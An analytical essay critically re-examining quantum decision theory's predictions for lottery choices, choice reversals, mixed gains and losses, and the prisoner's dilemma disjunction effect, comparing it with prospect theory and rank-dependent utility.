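The 2018 article also gives two scores incorrectly. For lottery 1 in Problem 2, it gives 16.57, but the formula gives 2.5 × 10^0.33 = 5.34. The printed score includes a payoff of 2.4 with probability 0.67, which the 2017 article lists by mistake in place of a payoff of zero. For lottery 2 in Problem 11, the 2018 article gives −59.86, which is −6 × 10^0.999. The correct score is −6 × 10^0.001 = −6.01, because the loss has a probability of 0.001.

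Neither slip changes a sign or a predicted share, but correcting Problem 2 reduces the difference between the attraction indices from 0.518 to 0.009. The indices are then nearly equal, although they look clearly different in the article. The theory still assigns the problem the full attraction factor.

### Prospect theory on the same problems

Cumulative prospect theory with the median parameters from Tversky and Kahneman (1992) correctly predicts the majority choice in ten of the fourteen problems. It fails in Problems 5, 7, 10 and 13.

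The formulas narrowly get Problems 5 and 10 wrong. In Problem 5, for example, most people preferred the 90 per cent chance of 3,000, but the formulas value the 45 per cent chance of 6,000 about 2 per cent higher. The errors in Problems 7 and 13 are clearer and come from the cumulative weights. In Problem 7, the payoffs of 4,000 and 2,000 each have a probability of 0.25, but their weights are 0.291 and 0.130. The 1979 version gives both payoffs the same weight, so a concave value function is enough to make 4,000 and 2,000 together worth more than 6,000, as the majority's choice requires.

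With exponents of 0.62 for gains and 0.70 for losses, and the same weighting parameters, cumulative prospect theory also matches all fourteen majorities, including the four it missed before, though some margins are thin. These exponents were chosen to match the fourteen answers, so this is a fit, not a prediction. Still, it shows that a perfect score on these problems cannot distinguish the two theories.

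Quantum decision theory predicts the percentages more accurately than the logistic rule does. With the 1992 medians and φ at 0.0055, the value that reproduces Problem 3, the logistic rule has a mean error of about 22 percentage points over the fourteen problems. It does especially badly when probabilities are very small, because the difference in value is then small too. In Problem 6 it predicts that 51 per cent will choose the 0.1 per cent chance of 6,000, while the quantum rules predict 77 per cent and the observed share was 73 per cent. The comparison is not quite even, because the 1992 parameters were estimated from other people's choices between other lotteries, whereas Yukalov and Sornette knew how people had answered these problems when they chose their rules.

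### The missing bonus and the omitted problems

Problem 12 differs from the question that people answered in 1979. In the wording reprinted by the magazine Financial Advisor, they read that they had been given $2,000 in addition to whatever they owned, and chose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Of this group, 69 per cent gambled. Another group read that they had been given $1,000, and chose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. Of these, 84 per cent took the sure gain.

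With the bonus included, both groups chose between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. The 2018 article uses the loss version without its bonus. If we include the bonus, the gamble scores 9.49 and the sure amount 15, and the theory predicts that 23 per cent will gamble, whereas 69 per cent did. The theory's success in Problem 12 therefore depends on measuring gains and losses from a reference point that already includes the bonus. That is a central idea of prospect theory, and it does not follow from the quantum formalism.

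The 2018 article leaves out the gain version and one other money problem from 1979, although it includes their mirror images. Without the bonus, the gamble in the gain version scores 3.16 and the sure gain scores 5. With q still at 0.274, the rule predicts that 23 per cent will choose the gamble, and 16 per cent did. The other omitted problem offers a 0.1 per cent chance of 5,000 or a sure 5. The rule predicts that 77 per cent will choose the long shot, and 72 per cent did. The rule gets both majorities right with modest errors, so leaving these problems out did not make the theory look better.

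### Later tests

Yukalov includes both of these problems in his 2022 article, which covers eighteen. Using a base of 30 and a q of 0.25, he again predicts the majority choice correctly in every problem. On average he predicts that 75 per cent will choose the more popular lottery, and 77 per cent did. The errors in individual problems average 8.7 percentage points and are again larger for losses (10.6) than for gains (7.1).

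The larger set adds little new evidence. One of the additional problems, a choice between a sure loss of 5 and an even chance of losing 10 or nothing, is Problem 12 with the amounts multiplied by ten, and Yukalov reports the same 69 per cent for it. The unit affects neither f nor the sign of q, so this counts one success twice. Yukalov also writes that people preferred the lottery with the higher expected utility in only two of the eighteen cases. By his own figures, they did so in three, and in twelve of the others the expected utilities are equal, so the theory he criticises makes no prediction.

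The experiment by Murphy and ten Brincke provided new choices on 91 problems. In the 2017 article, Yukalov and Sornette count one of these problems as irresolute and predict an average q of 0.17, which matches the average they find. This tests the size of q better than the fourteen problems do, because nobody selected the lotteries to produce a paradox. But they calculate each q by subtracting the utility factor from the observed share, so its sign comes from the choices themselves. Yukalov does the same with these data in 2022. Neither article uses the attractiveness score to predict which lottery people will prefer.

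Other work fits the attraction factor to newer data. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* reports that one fitted version outperformed cumulative prospect theory and several machine-learning methods, including a neural network. Such results support adding a second term to utility, but not the fixed rules of 2018. Yukalov warns that parameters fitted to one set of lotteries may not suit another. He points out that the formula fitted to the 91 problems gives no attraction when two utilities are equal, as the expected values are in eight of the fourteen problems. In 2026, Yukalov and Yukalova use the Allais paradox, on which Problems 1 and 2 are modelled, as their worked example.

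However, the 2017 article prints the payoffs and choices for the 35 gain problems in Murphy and ten Brincke's experiment, so anyone can apply the 2018 sign rule to them. Most participants chose the lottery with the higher score in 28 of the 35 problems in each of the two sessions. Picking the lottery with the higher expected value matches the majority choice in 29 problems in the first session and 27 in the second. The two methods disagree in only five problems, and neither is consistently better in those.

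The percentages give a similar result. With the utility factor alone, the mean error in the first session is 17.5 points. Adding an attraction term q of 0.17, with its sign taken from the score, reduces the error to about 12 points. Ignoring the score and giving the positive q to the lottery with the higher expected value reduces it to about 13. On these problems, most of the improvement comes from predicting a larger majority for the better lottery, and very little comes from the powers of ten.

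Ten of the 35 problems form a series that shows where both the score and the expected value fail to predict most people's choices. One lottery pays 40 or 32, the other pays 77 or 2, and the chance of the higher payoff in each rises from 10 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Both methods predict a switch to the riskier lottery when that chance reaches 50 per cent, but most participants did not switch until it reached 70 per cent. At 50 per cent, the theory predicts that 31 per cent will choose the safer lottery, but 64 per cent did so in the first session and 65 per cent in the second.

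## Mixed gains and losses: the comparison with cumulative prospect theory

The fourteen problems of 1979 contain no mixed lotteries, but 31 of the 91 choice problems in Murphy and ten Brincke's experiment do. Kovalenko and colleagues used that experiment to compare quantum decision theory with logit-CPT. They replaced the fixed rules of 2018 with formulas whose parameters they estimated from the choices.

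The 142 participants came from the subject pool of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. In 35 pairs of lotteries all the payoffs were gains, in 25 they were all losses, and in another 25 both lotteries were mixed. In the remaining six pairs, participants could either accept a mixed lottery or refuse it and get nothing. These six are the choices for which the 2018 utility factor breaks down. Every lottery had at most two payoffs, between −100 and 100.

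*Horse-race between decision-making models* (Ferro, 2018), a master's thesis that Sornette supervised, describes how participants were paid. They received 10 euros and then won or lost a tenth of the outcome of one lottery they had chosen. The largest possible loss therefore cost them the whole 10 euros. In the second session, two weeks later, they saw the same questions in a different order.

### Choice reversals

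On average, participants reversed 29 per cent of their choices between the two sessions. The majority choice was much more stable, staying the same in 87 of the 91 pairs.

Kovalenko and colleagues explain this with a model that has no adjustable parameters. If everyone chooses lottery A with the same probability p, and each person's two choices are independent, the predicted share of reversals is 2p(1 − p), because switches from A to B and from B to A each have probability p(1 − p). The predicted share is 50 per cent when the group is evenly divided and 18 per cent when nine people in ten choose the same lottery.

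With p taken from the first session, this formula follows the general pattern of reversals well. But it predicts too many, especially when the group is almost evenly divided. The reason is that people differ. If each person has their own probability, the expected share of reversals is

2p(1 − p) − 2 × (variance of the individual probabilities)

where p is now the group average.

Kovalenko and colleagues use the simplest kind of variation, which is two groups. They measured how often each person agreed with the majority and found that two overlapping clusters described the results better than one. The 103 people they call majoritarians agreed with the majority in about 76 per cent of choices, and the 39 contrarians in about 61 per cent. If p is the overall share choosing the more popular lottery, the fitted probabilities for the two groups are

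p₁ = p + 0.6p(1 − p) for majoritarians

p₂ = p − 1.6p(1 − p) for contrarians

For a pair with p = 0.6, these are 0.744 and 0.216. The majoritarians then reverse 38 per cent of their choices and the contrarians 34 per cent. The average is 37 per cent, compared with 48 per cent if everyone were alike.

This model fits the reversals closely, but its description of the contrarians is implausible when the group is nearly tied. Contrarians choose A with a probability of about 0.1 if just over half the group prefers A, but about 0.9 if just under half does, because B is then the popular lottery. Participants could not see what the others chose, so nothing could cause such a jump. Kovalenko and colleagues do not claim a strong theoretical basis for these formulas.

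They also connect the reversals with the quarter law. If the two groups are the same size and p is one half, the best fit puts the groups' probabilities at 0.75 and 0.25, each exactly 0.25 away from p. But the clusters they estimate are unequal, with 73 per cent majoritarians, and the differences are then +0.15 and −0.40.

The reversals are evidence against the simplest error model, which assumes that people slip at a fixed rate. A slip rate of about 18 per cent would produce a reversal rate of 29 per cent. But at least 18 per cent of people would then choose the less popular lottery in every pair, whereas in some pairs almost everyone made the same choice. The logistic rule avoids this problem because its choice probabilities can take any value. It gives the same formula for reversals as quantum decision theory, so the reversals are not evidence for one over the other.

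### The fitted model

For the utility factor f of lottery A, Kovalenko and colleagues use the choice probability from logit-CPT. They then add an attraction factor:

p(A) = f + min(f, 1 − f) × tanh(a[U(A) − U(B)])

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. It takes the place of the cosine in the quantum formula, and multiplying by min(f, 1 − f) keeps the attraction factor within the two-mode limit. U is the expected value of a second utility function:

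u(x) = 1 − exp(−η[100 + x])

Here 100 is the initial 10 euros in the units of the lotteries. This function has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that adding a fixed amount to a person's wealth does not change which gambles the person prefers. The parameter η measures risk aversion, and a measures how strongly U affects the choice.

Kovalenko and colleagues chose the hyperbolic tangent and this utility function to suit the lotteries in the experiment. Neither follows from the quantum formalism. The complete model has seven parameters, two more than logit-CPT. Ferro gives the parameter estimates for the whole group to four decimal places, and they are rounded here to three or more significant figures.

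| Model | α | λ | δ | γ | φ | η | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-CPT | 0.731 | 1.113 | 0.877 | 0.651 | 0.295 | – | – |
| Quantum model | 0.689 | 1.016 | 0.886 | 0.628 | 0.370 | 0.0523 | 1.474 |

One of the mixed pairs shows how the formula works. Lottery A gives a 0.61 probability of winning 96 and a 0.39 probability of losing 67. Lottery B gives an even chance of winning 71 or losing 26.

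The first step is to value both lotteries by cumulative prospect theory, with the parameters of the quantum model. The gain of 96 has a value of 23.24 and a weight of 0.566, and the loss of 67 has a value of −18.42 and a weight of 0.426. Lottery A is therefore worth 0.566 × 23.24 − 0.426 × 18.42 = 5.30. The same calculation gives 4.59 for lottery B. The difference is 0.71, and the logistic rule turns it into a utility factor of

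f = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.370 × 0.71)) = 0.566

For the attraction factor, U(A) is 0.931 and U(B) is 0.990. Lottery B has the higher value because its possible loss is much smaller. The attraction factor of A is

q = 0.434 × tanh(1.474 × [0.931 − 0.990]) = −0.038

and the predicted share choosing A is 0.566 − 0.038 = 0.528.

Logit-CPT with its own parameters predicts 0.539, so the two models differ by one percentage point for this pair. The difference is larger for a pair of loss-only lotteries in which one carries a risk of losing almost everything. Lottery A loses 95 with probability 0.34 and otherwise 8, while lottery B loses 42 with probability 0.93 and otherwise 30.

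| Pair | f for A | q for A | Quantum prediction for A | Logit-CPT prediction for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: 96 or −67 against 71 or −26 | 0.566 | −0.038 | 0.528 | 0.539 |
| Losses: −95 or −8 against −42 or −30 | 0.600 | −0.126 | 0.474 | 0.583 |

Both pairs are among the four in which the majority choice changed between the sessions, so the share choosing A must have crossed one half. For the second pair, this fits the quantum prediction better than the logit-CPT prediction.

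The fixed rules of 2018 do badly here. They give lottery A a positive attraction factor in both pairs, whereas the fitted factor is negative. With a q of 0.25, they predict that 84 per cent will choose A in the mixed pair and 77 per cent in the pair of losses. These pairs are a hard test for the fixed rules, which almost never predict a close result when the utility factors are nearly equal. But the opposite signs show that the fitted attraction factor and the 2018 attraction factor are different quantities.

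### Aversion to large losses

The fitted attraction factor almost entirely reflects aversion to large losses. The exponential in the second utility function, exp(−η[100 + x]), is 0.77 for a loss of 95, 0.18 for a loss of 67 and 0.02 for a loss of 26. It is 0.005 at zero and smaller for gains. In a choice between gains, the two values of U can therefore differ by at most about 0.005, and the attraction factor cannot exceed 0.004 in size.

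This is far from the quarter law. It also means that the fitted attraction factor cannot explain the preference for a sure gain, although explaining it was one of the factor's main purposes in 2018. In the fitted model, the probability weights and curved value function of cumulative prospect theory explain that preference instead.

The attraction factor also explains why the estimate of loss aversion, λ, falls from 1.11 to 1.02. In logit-CPT, λ multiplies all losses by the same number, so that number has to fit both a mild dislike of small losses and a strong dislike of large ones. The curvature of the value function makes this harder. When the loss grows by 42 per cent, from 67 to 95, its value in the quantum model's utility factor grows by only 27 per cent. Over the same range, the exponential in the second utility function more than quadruples. Once this term accounts for the large losses,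 λ only has to fit the smaller ones, for which these participants showed almost no extra aversion.

Kovalenko and colleagues take the lower λ as a sign that interference explains the choices better. But a lower λ does not mean that people are less averse to losses overall, since another term now captures part of that aversion. Both estimates are also much lower than the median of 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman found in 1992. The payment scheme may be part of the reason, because participants could lose only money that the experimenters had just given them. It may also explain the shape of the attraction term, which rises most steeply where people risked losing nearly all of that money.

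### Fit and prediction

Kovalenko and colleagues estimated both models from the first session and used the same parameters to predict the second. For each pair of lotteries, they squared the difference between the predicted and observed shares, then added up the squares. The mixed pairs in the next table include the six with the option of refusing.

| Pairs | Logit-CPT, first session | Quantum, first session | Logit-CPT, second session | Quantum, second session |
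|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 91 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 35 with gains | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 25 with losses | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 31 mixed | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The quantum model has the smaller error in every case. Dividing the totals for the second session by 91 and taking the square root gives a typical error of 9.1 percentage points for logit-CPT and 8.1 for the quantum model. For losses alone, the typical error is 10.2 points for logit-CPT and 7.2 for the quantum model.

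Mixed lotteries contribute little to the improvement in prediction. By Ferro's more precise figures, 78 per cent of the reduction in the second session's error comes from the pairs with losses, 13 per cent from the mixed pairs and 9 per cent from the pairs with gains. The attraction factor reduced the error for mixed pairs by 0.096 in the first session but by only 0.022 in the second, so most of the better fit for mixed lotteries did not carry over.

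The small improvement for gains comes from the other parameters, which can fit the gains a little better when they no longer have to account for large losses. The attraction factor is practically zero for gains, so it cannot produce the improvement directly.

Predicting the second session is also easier than predicting new choices, because the people and the lotteries are the same. One could predict that each lottery would have the same share as before. If people's choice probabilities did not change and their choices were independent, the 29 per cent reversal rate implies an expected squared error of about 0.19 for this method, well below the quantum model's 0.59. This method does not explain the choices, but the comparison shows that both models still miss much of the stable differences between lotteries.

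Kovalenko and colleagues also estimated the models for each group separately. The attraction factor was stronger among majoritarians (a = 2.07) than in the whole sample. Among contrarians, a was only 0.61 and η rose from 0.05 to 0.14, so the attraction factor mattered only for the most extreme losses. The prediction error for the contrarians' second session was 1.04 with logit-CPT and 0.97 with the quantum model. These errors are larger than for the whole sample partly because shares in a group of 39 people vary more by chance.

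### Predicting individual choices

For individuals, the quantum model correctly predicted 74 per cent of the choices in the second session, and logit-CPT 73 per cent. Guessing that everyone would repeat their first choice would have been right 71 per cent of the time.

Kovalenko and colleagues attribute the small difference between the models to a limit on how predictable choices can be. If someone chooses A with probability 0.7, the best prediction is always A, and it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. They calculated from the fitted probabilities that 75 per cent of predictions should be correct on average, close to the observed 74 per cent. For more than half of the participants, there was less than a 5 per cent chance of correctly predicting over 85 per cent of their choices.

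This calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are right. A model with less information about people would give probabilities closer to one half and so imply a lower limit. The reversals provide a limit that does not depend on either model. If each person has a stable probability for each pair and chooses independently in the two sessions, a reversal rate of 29 per cent means that the best possible predictions would be right between 71 and 82 per cent of the time. The lower figure applies if people choose completely at random in some pairs and never change their minds in the others. The upper figure applies if they are equally consistent in all pairs. The two models may be close to the limit, or there may be room to improve by about eight percentage points.

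The individual estimates use a method from *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2018), where Murphy and ten Brincke stabilize each person's estimates with information about the whole group. The method penalizes parameter values that are rare in the group, which matters when several sets of parameters fit one person's choices almost equally well.

The penalty also affects how to read the average log-likelihood per person. A log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices people made, and a value closer to zero is better. For the second session, Kovalenko and colleagues report −99.31 for logit-CPT and −98.34 for the quantum model, whereas tossing a coin would score 91 × ln(0.5) = −63.1. Even in the first session, to which they fitted the models, the averages are worse than a coin toss, at −86.53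 and −85.77. A log-likelihood without the penalty could not be that low after fitting, because setting φ to zero turns logit-CPT into a coin toss.

The published formula for individual fits multiplies the probability of a person's choices by the densities of α, λ, γ and δ. These densities are the penalty, and the reported figures presumably include their logarithms. When everyone shares the same parameters, Ferro's totals of −7,431.5 for logit-CPT and −7,371.9 for the quantum model are −52.3 and −51.9 per person. The individual fits should describe the choices about as well or better, so to explain the whole gap in the first session, the logarithms of the four densities would have to sum to about −34 per person. Each density would then average about 0.0002, which is hard to reconcile with parameter values that are meant to be typical of the group, so the published formulas do not fully explain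 the reported figures.

Kovalenko and colleagues found a higher value for the quantum model in about two thirds of the participants. The figures may mix the penalty with the fit to the choices, so the difference of 0.97 between the averages cannot be taken as a measure of predictive accuracy alone. It is also small compared with the drop of almost 13 for both models from the first session to the second.

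### Whether the added term is quantum

For the group as a whole, Kovalenko and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the improvement justifies two more parameters. The test statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods, which is 119.2 with the totals Ferro gives. If the simpler model were true, then by Samuel Wilks's theorem the statistic should follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceed 5.99 only 5 per cent of the time.

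But Wilks's theorem does not apply here in its usual form. Logit-CPT is the special case a = 0, where η has no effect on any prediction, so the data cannot determine it. Fitting the larger model selects the η that best matches the noise, which makes large values of the statistic more common than the chi-squared distribution implies. One can find the correct threshold by simulating choices from logit-CPT and fitting both models to each simulated set.

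The statistic is 119.2, so this correction alone is unlikely to change the conclusion. A more serious problem is that the test treats 12,922 choices as independent draws from the same probabilities, although they come from only 142 people who differ from one another. Someone who fears large losses will tend to avoid them in many pairs. Resampling whole people instead of single choices would account for this. The result would lose significance at the 5 per cent level only if the dependence had inflated the statistic about twentyfold, so the added term probably improves the description of these data.

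That does not make the term quantum, because it contains only an ordinary difference in expected utility. A classical process with two steps gives exactly the same choice probabilities. The chooser first makes a provisional choice according to logit-CPT. If the chosen lottery has the lower U, the chooser then switches with probability

|tanh(a[U(A) − U(B)])| × min(1, (1 − g)/g)

where g is the probability of having provisionally chosen that lottery. In the pair of losses, 60 per cent provisionally choose A and 21 per cent of them switch to B, leaving 47 per cent. This matches the quantum prediction, and it will do so for any pair and any parameters. The process has no amplitudes or interference, just a second look at the worst outcome.

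A simpler classical model, also with seven parameters, would add a multiple of U(A) − U(B) to the difference in value inside the logistic rule. Comparing the quantum model with this one would show whether the particular form of the quantum formula helps. The comparison with logit-CPT shows only that some allowance for large losses helps. Kovalenko and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they describe their work as a joint test of logit-CPT and the chosen attraction factor, and recommend trying other utility factors.

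### Rank-dependent utility

Ferro took up that recommendation with rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982. Like cumulative prospect theory, it weights payoffs according to their rank as well as their probability. Unlike cumulative prospect theory, it applies utility to final wealth and needs no reference point. For a lottery that pays x₁ with probability p₁ and otherwise the smaller amount x₂, the value is

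V = w(p₁)v(W + x₁) + [1 − w(p₁)]v(W + x₂)

where W is the initial wealth, again set at 100. Ferro tried two utility functions, a power function with one parameter and a more flexible function with two. The flexible one can curve in different directions at different levels of wealth. For each version, he compared the classical model with one that adds the attraction factor, and he obtained these squared errors for the whole group.

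| Model | Parameters | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent, power utility | 4 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| The same with attraction | 6 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Rank-dependent, flexible utility | 5 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| The same with attraction | 7 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Logit-CPT | 5 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| The same with attraction | 7 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The attraction factor improves all three classical models, but cumulative prospect theory is the best starting point. With the attraction factor, the flexible utility function changes from risk seeking to risk averse at a wealth of about 92, close to the 100 that people started with. Ferro regards this as informal support for the reference point in cumulative prospect theory.

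However, the attraction factor does not have the same meaning in all three models. With the power function, the estimate of a is −0.084, so people are slightly attracted to the lottery with the lower U. With the flexible function and with logit-CPT, a is positive. All three models are fitted to the same choices by the same people, so the change of sign suggests that the attraction factor corrects whatever errors each classical model leaves. This counts against Ferro's suggestion that the negative value may be a sign of irrational behaviour.

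In the second session, a different classical model achieves about half of the quantum extension's improvement over logit-CPT for the pairs with losses. The squared error on these pairs is 0.259 for logit-CPT, 0.126 for its quantum extension, and 0.193 for rank-dependent utility with the power function, which has four parameters. The overall error of rank-dependent utility is higher because it is much worse than logit-CPT for gains and mixed lotteries.

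The model that best describes the pooled choices is not the best model for most individual participants. In a working paper, Ferro, Kovalenko and Sornette (2021) report that rank-dependent utility, with or without the attraction factor, describes more participants than cumulative prospect theory does. They published the study in the Journal of Economic Psychology as *Quantum decision theory augments rank-dependent expected utility and cumulative prospect theory*.

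The thesis gives more detail on how uncertain this classification is. For each participant, Ferro chose the better of the classical and quantum versions of rank-dependent utility, did the same for cumulative prospect theory, and tested whether the two chosen models differed significantly. With Quang Vuong's test, which compares average log-likelihoods, the difference was not significant for 70 to 80 per cent of participants. With Kevin Clarke's less cautious test, which counts how many choices each model describes better, it was not significant for 40 to 45 per cent, and the results tended to favour rank-dependent utility.

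No participant whom Clarke's test classified clearly in both sessions switched from one family to the other. People may therefore differ persistently in whether they think in terms of total wealth or of gains and losses. The attraction factor was less stable, as 19 per cent of participants moved between the classical and quantum versions of rank-dependent utility.

Ferro also found that a quantum version described most participants better than its classical counterpart, but the first step of his procedure always rates one version as better, even when the difference is tiny. With rank-dependent utility, the quantum version had the higher likelihood for 70 per cent of participants in the first session and 55 per cent in the second. The models predicted choices almost equally well. Both rank-dependent versions and logit-CPT predicted 73 per cent of choices correctly, and the quantum extension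 of logit-CPT predicted 74 per cent.

### Other comparisons and Birnbaum's objection

The studies by Kovalenko and Ferro come from Sornette's group and use the same 142 people. *A Subjective Model of Human Decision Making Based on Quantum Decision Theory* (Zhang and Kjellström, 2021) models how individuals choose under different amounts of risk, gain and time pressure. On two datasets, its quantum model predicted choices better than a neural network, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) and a model based on cumulative prospect theory. This supports the quantum model's practical usefulness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of interference. A test of that effect would need to give the classical model the same information about time pressure and an equally flexible second term.

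Researchers working on the classical models have generally compared them with one another. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014) examined how well cumulative prospect theory and a rival model by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum generalise across two sessions. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* (2025) gives prospect theory a more flexible value function, especially around small payoffs. Neither paper tests the attraction factor, but the second shows that classical researchers are also adding flexibility where the standard formulas fit poorly.

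Birnbaum's 2006 article *Evidence against prospect theories in gambles with positive, negative, and mixed consequences*, cited by Kovalenko and colleagues, extends to losses and mixed lotteries a case against cumulative prospect theory that he first made with gains. Part of that case concerns how a lottery is divided up. Suppose that 20 of 100 tickets win 50 dollars. We can describe them as 20 red tickets, or as 10 red and 10 blue tickets that each win 50 dollars. Cumulative prospect theory gives both descriptions the same value, whatever its value function and parameters, because the weights depend on the total probability of winning at least a given amount. Birnbaum found in experiments that such splitting changes people's choices.

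His rival theory, the transfer-of-attention-exchange model, gives a weight to each separately described outcome and moves some of the weight from better outcomes to worse ones. Splitting an outcome changes the weights, so it can change the choice.

Mixed lotteries allow another test of cumulative prospect theory, which values a lottery's gains and losses separately and adds the results. If someone prefers the gains of lottery A to those of lottery B (with all losses replaced by zero) and the losses of A to those of B (with all gains replaced by zero), the theory implies that they prefer A as a whole. This property, called gain-loss separability, also holds for every choice of parameters, so a systematic violation would count against the theory itself.

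The 91 pairs cannot test the effect of splitting one outcome into two identical ones, because no lottery has more than two payoffs. The fitted quantum model would not explain that effect anyway, because its utility factor comes from cumulative prospect theory and its attraction factor from expected utility, and splitting changes neither. Splitting does change the attractiveness score of 2018, which is also why that score can favour a lottery that is worse in every case. The fitted model predicts the shares in this experiment better than logit-CPT does, but it omits this score, the only part of the earlier theory that could respond to splitting.

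## From lotteries to games: the prisoner's dilemma

In a lottery, the payoff depends on chance, and the chooser knows the probabilities. In a game, the payoff also depends on what another player does. Yukalov and Sornette (2018) extend quantum decision theory to games by treating the other player's action as the chance event in a lottery.

### Turning a game into lotteries

Suppose that two players each choose between cooperating and defecting, and that you expect the other player to cooperate with probability c. Each of your actions is then a lottery:

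cooperate: R with probability c, S with probability 1 − c

defect: T with probability c, P with probability 1 − c

In the prisoner's dilemma, you receive R if you and the other player both cooperate, S if only you cooperate, T if only you defect, and P if you both defect. If the other player cooperates with probability c, your expected utility is cR + (1 − c)S from cooperating and cT + (1 − c)P from defecting. You can then treat the two options as lotteries and apply the same rules.

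Game theorists calculate expected payoffs in the same way. Quantum decision theory also treats the other player's unknown action as the unresolved hesitation in the formula, with cooperation and defection as its two modes. If you know what the other player has done, no uncertainty remains, so Yukalov and Sornette expect the attraction factor to vanish and the theory to reduce to its classical form.

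The reduction does not determine c. Yukalov and Sornette set it to 1/2, on the grounds that neither player knows anything about the other's choice.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the disjunction effect

Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police hold two prisoners apart and offer each a deal for betraying the other. Staying silent counts as cooperation and betrayal as defection. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S. One of the games in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, a 1992 article by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, has these payoffs for you (the other player's are the mirror image):

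| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 75 | 25 |
| You defect | 85 | 30 |

You get 10 more by defecting if the other player cooperates, and 5 more if the other player defects. The same holds for the other player, so two players who follow their own interests get 30 each when they could have had 75 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Frackiewicz, Gorczyca-Goraj and colleagues (2024), in *Nash equilibria in four-strategy quantum game extensions of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, define a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

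Shafir and Tversky had students play a series of such games, supposedly against a different student each time. Sometimes the students learned the opponent's move before choosing. They cooperated in 3 per cent of the games when they knew the opponent had defected, 16 per cent when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they did not know the opponent's move.

This pattern is called the disjunction effect. It conflicts with the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would defect after learning the other player's move, whichever it was, you should also defect without learning it. The 37 per cent cooperation rate also looks odd as a matter of probability. If some uninformed players expected defection, the others expected cooperation, and all acted as they would if they knew, their cooperation rate would be a weighted average of 3 and 16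 per cent, so it could not reach 37.

Tversky and Shafir found the same effect in a choice without an opponent. People imagined they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and decided whether to play it again. 69 per cent would play again after a win and 59 per cent after a loss, but only 36 per cent would before learning the result.

Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006) point out in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* that later studies of the prisoner's dilemma found weaker effects. In the economist Rachel Croson's 1999 experiment, where people played against real opponents, the cooperation rate was only 2 percentage points higher when players didn't know their opponent's choice than when they knew their opponent had cooperated. Shu Li and John Taplin found a difference of 6 percentage points in 2002.

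Busemeyer and colleagues tested 88 students at Indiana University. Shafir and Tversky's participants had unknowingly played against computer programs, but these students were told that their opponent was a computer. Each student played six different prisoner's dilemmas under all three conditions, mixed in with other games, and earned between 5 and 20 dollars. The effect was again large. The students cooperated in 34 per cent of games when they didn't know the opponent's move, 16 per cent when they knew it had cooperated and 9 per cent when they knew it had defected.

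### A prediction of 35 per cent

Yukalov and Sornette use the two informed cooperation rates as classical probabilities and average them with equal weights, which gives cooperation a utility factor of

f = ½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.03 = 0.095

They round this to 0.10 and add the quarter law's 0.25, which gives a predicted cooperation rate of 0.35. They call the agreement with the observed 0.37 remarkable. The 2018 article mistakenly credits the data to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, which is about lotteries, while *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* credits Tversky and Shafir.

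The same steps work for the repeated gamble. The average of 69 and 59 per cent is 64 per cent, and subtracting 25 points gives 39, close to the observed 36. Yukalov and Sornette had already presented the disjunction effect as interference in their 2008 survey. They stressed that they could estimate its size and that the attraction factors must add to zero.

The following table applies the calculation to all four experiments on the prisoner's dilemma. The percentages are cooperation rates.

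| Experiment | Other known to defect | Other known to cooperate | Unknown | f | Predicted rate, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 3% | 16% | 37% | 0.095 | 34.5% |
| Croson, 1999 | 33% | 68% | 70% | 0.505 | 75.5% |
| Li and Taplin, 2002 | 17% | 34% | 40% | 0.255 | 50.5% |
| Indiana University, 2006 | 9% | 16% | 34% | 0.125 | 37.5% |

The mean error is 5.5 percentage points, which is respectable for a rule with a fixed attraction factor. The four observed attraction factors (0.275, 0.195, 0.145 and 0.215) are all positive and average 0.21. The largest comes from the experiment that Yukalov and Sornette use as their example.

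The theory predicts only the gap between informed and uninformed choices, because the informed rates it uses are measured. To forecast behaviour in a new game, you would first have to run two of the experiment's three conditions to measure those rates.

### What the payoffs would predict

The 2018 article also has a formula that needs no measurements. With c = 1/2, the utility factor of cooperation is

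f = (R + S) / (R + S + T + P)

For the payoffs above, this is 100/215 = 0.465. Adding 0.25 gives a predicted cooperation rate of 71.5 per cent, almost twice the observed rate. The article states this formula but doesn't put any payoffs into it, and uses the measured 0.10 instead.

No choice of ordinary payoffs removes the problem. Frackiewicz and colleagues define the game to include the common condition 2R > T + S, under which two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other. Then T is less than 2R − S, and P is less than R, so the denominator of f is less than 4R. If no payoff is negative, f therefore exceeds 1/4, and the formula with an attraction factor of 0.25 predicts that a majority will cooperate in every such game. For Busemeyer and colleagues' example game, with payoffs of 20, 5, 25 and 10, it predicts a cooperation rate of 67 per cent, while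 the rate over their six games was 34 per cent.

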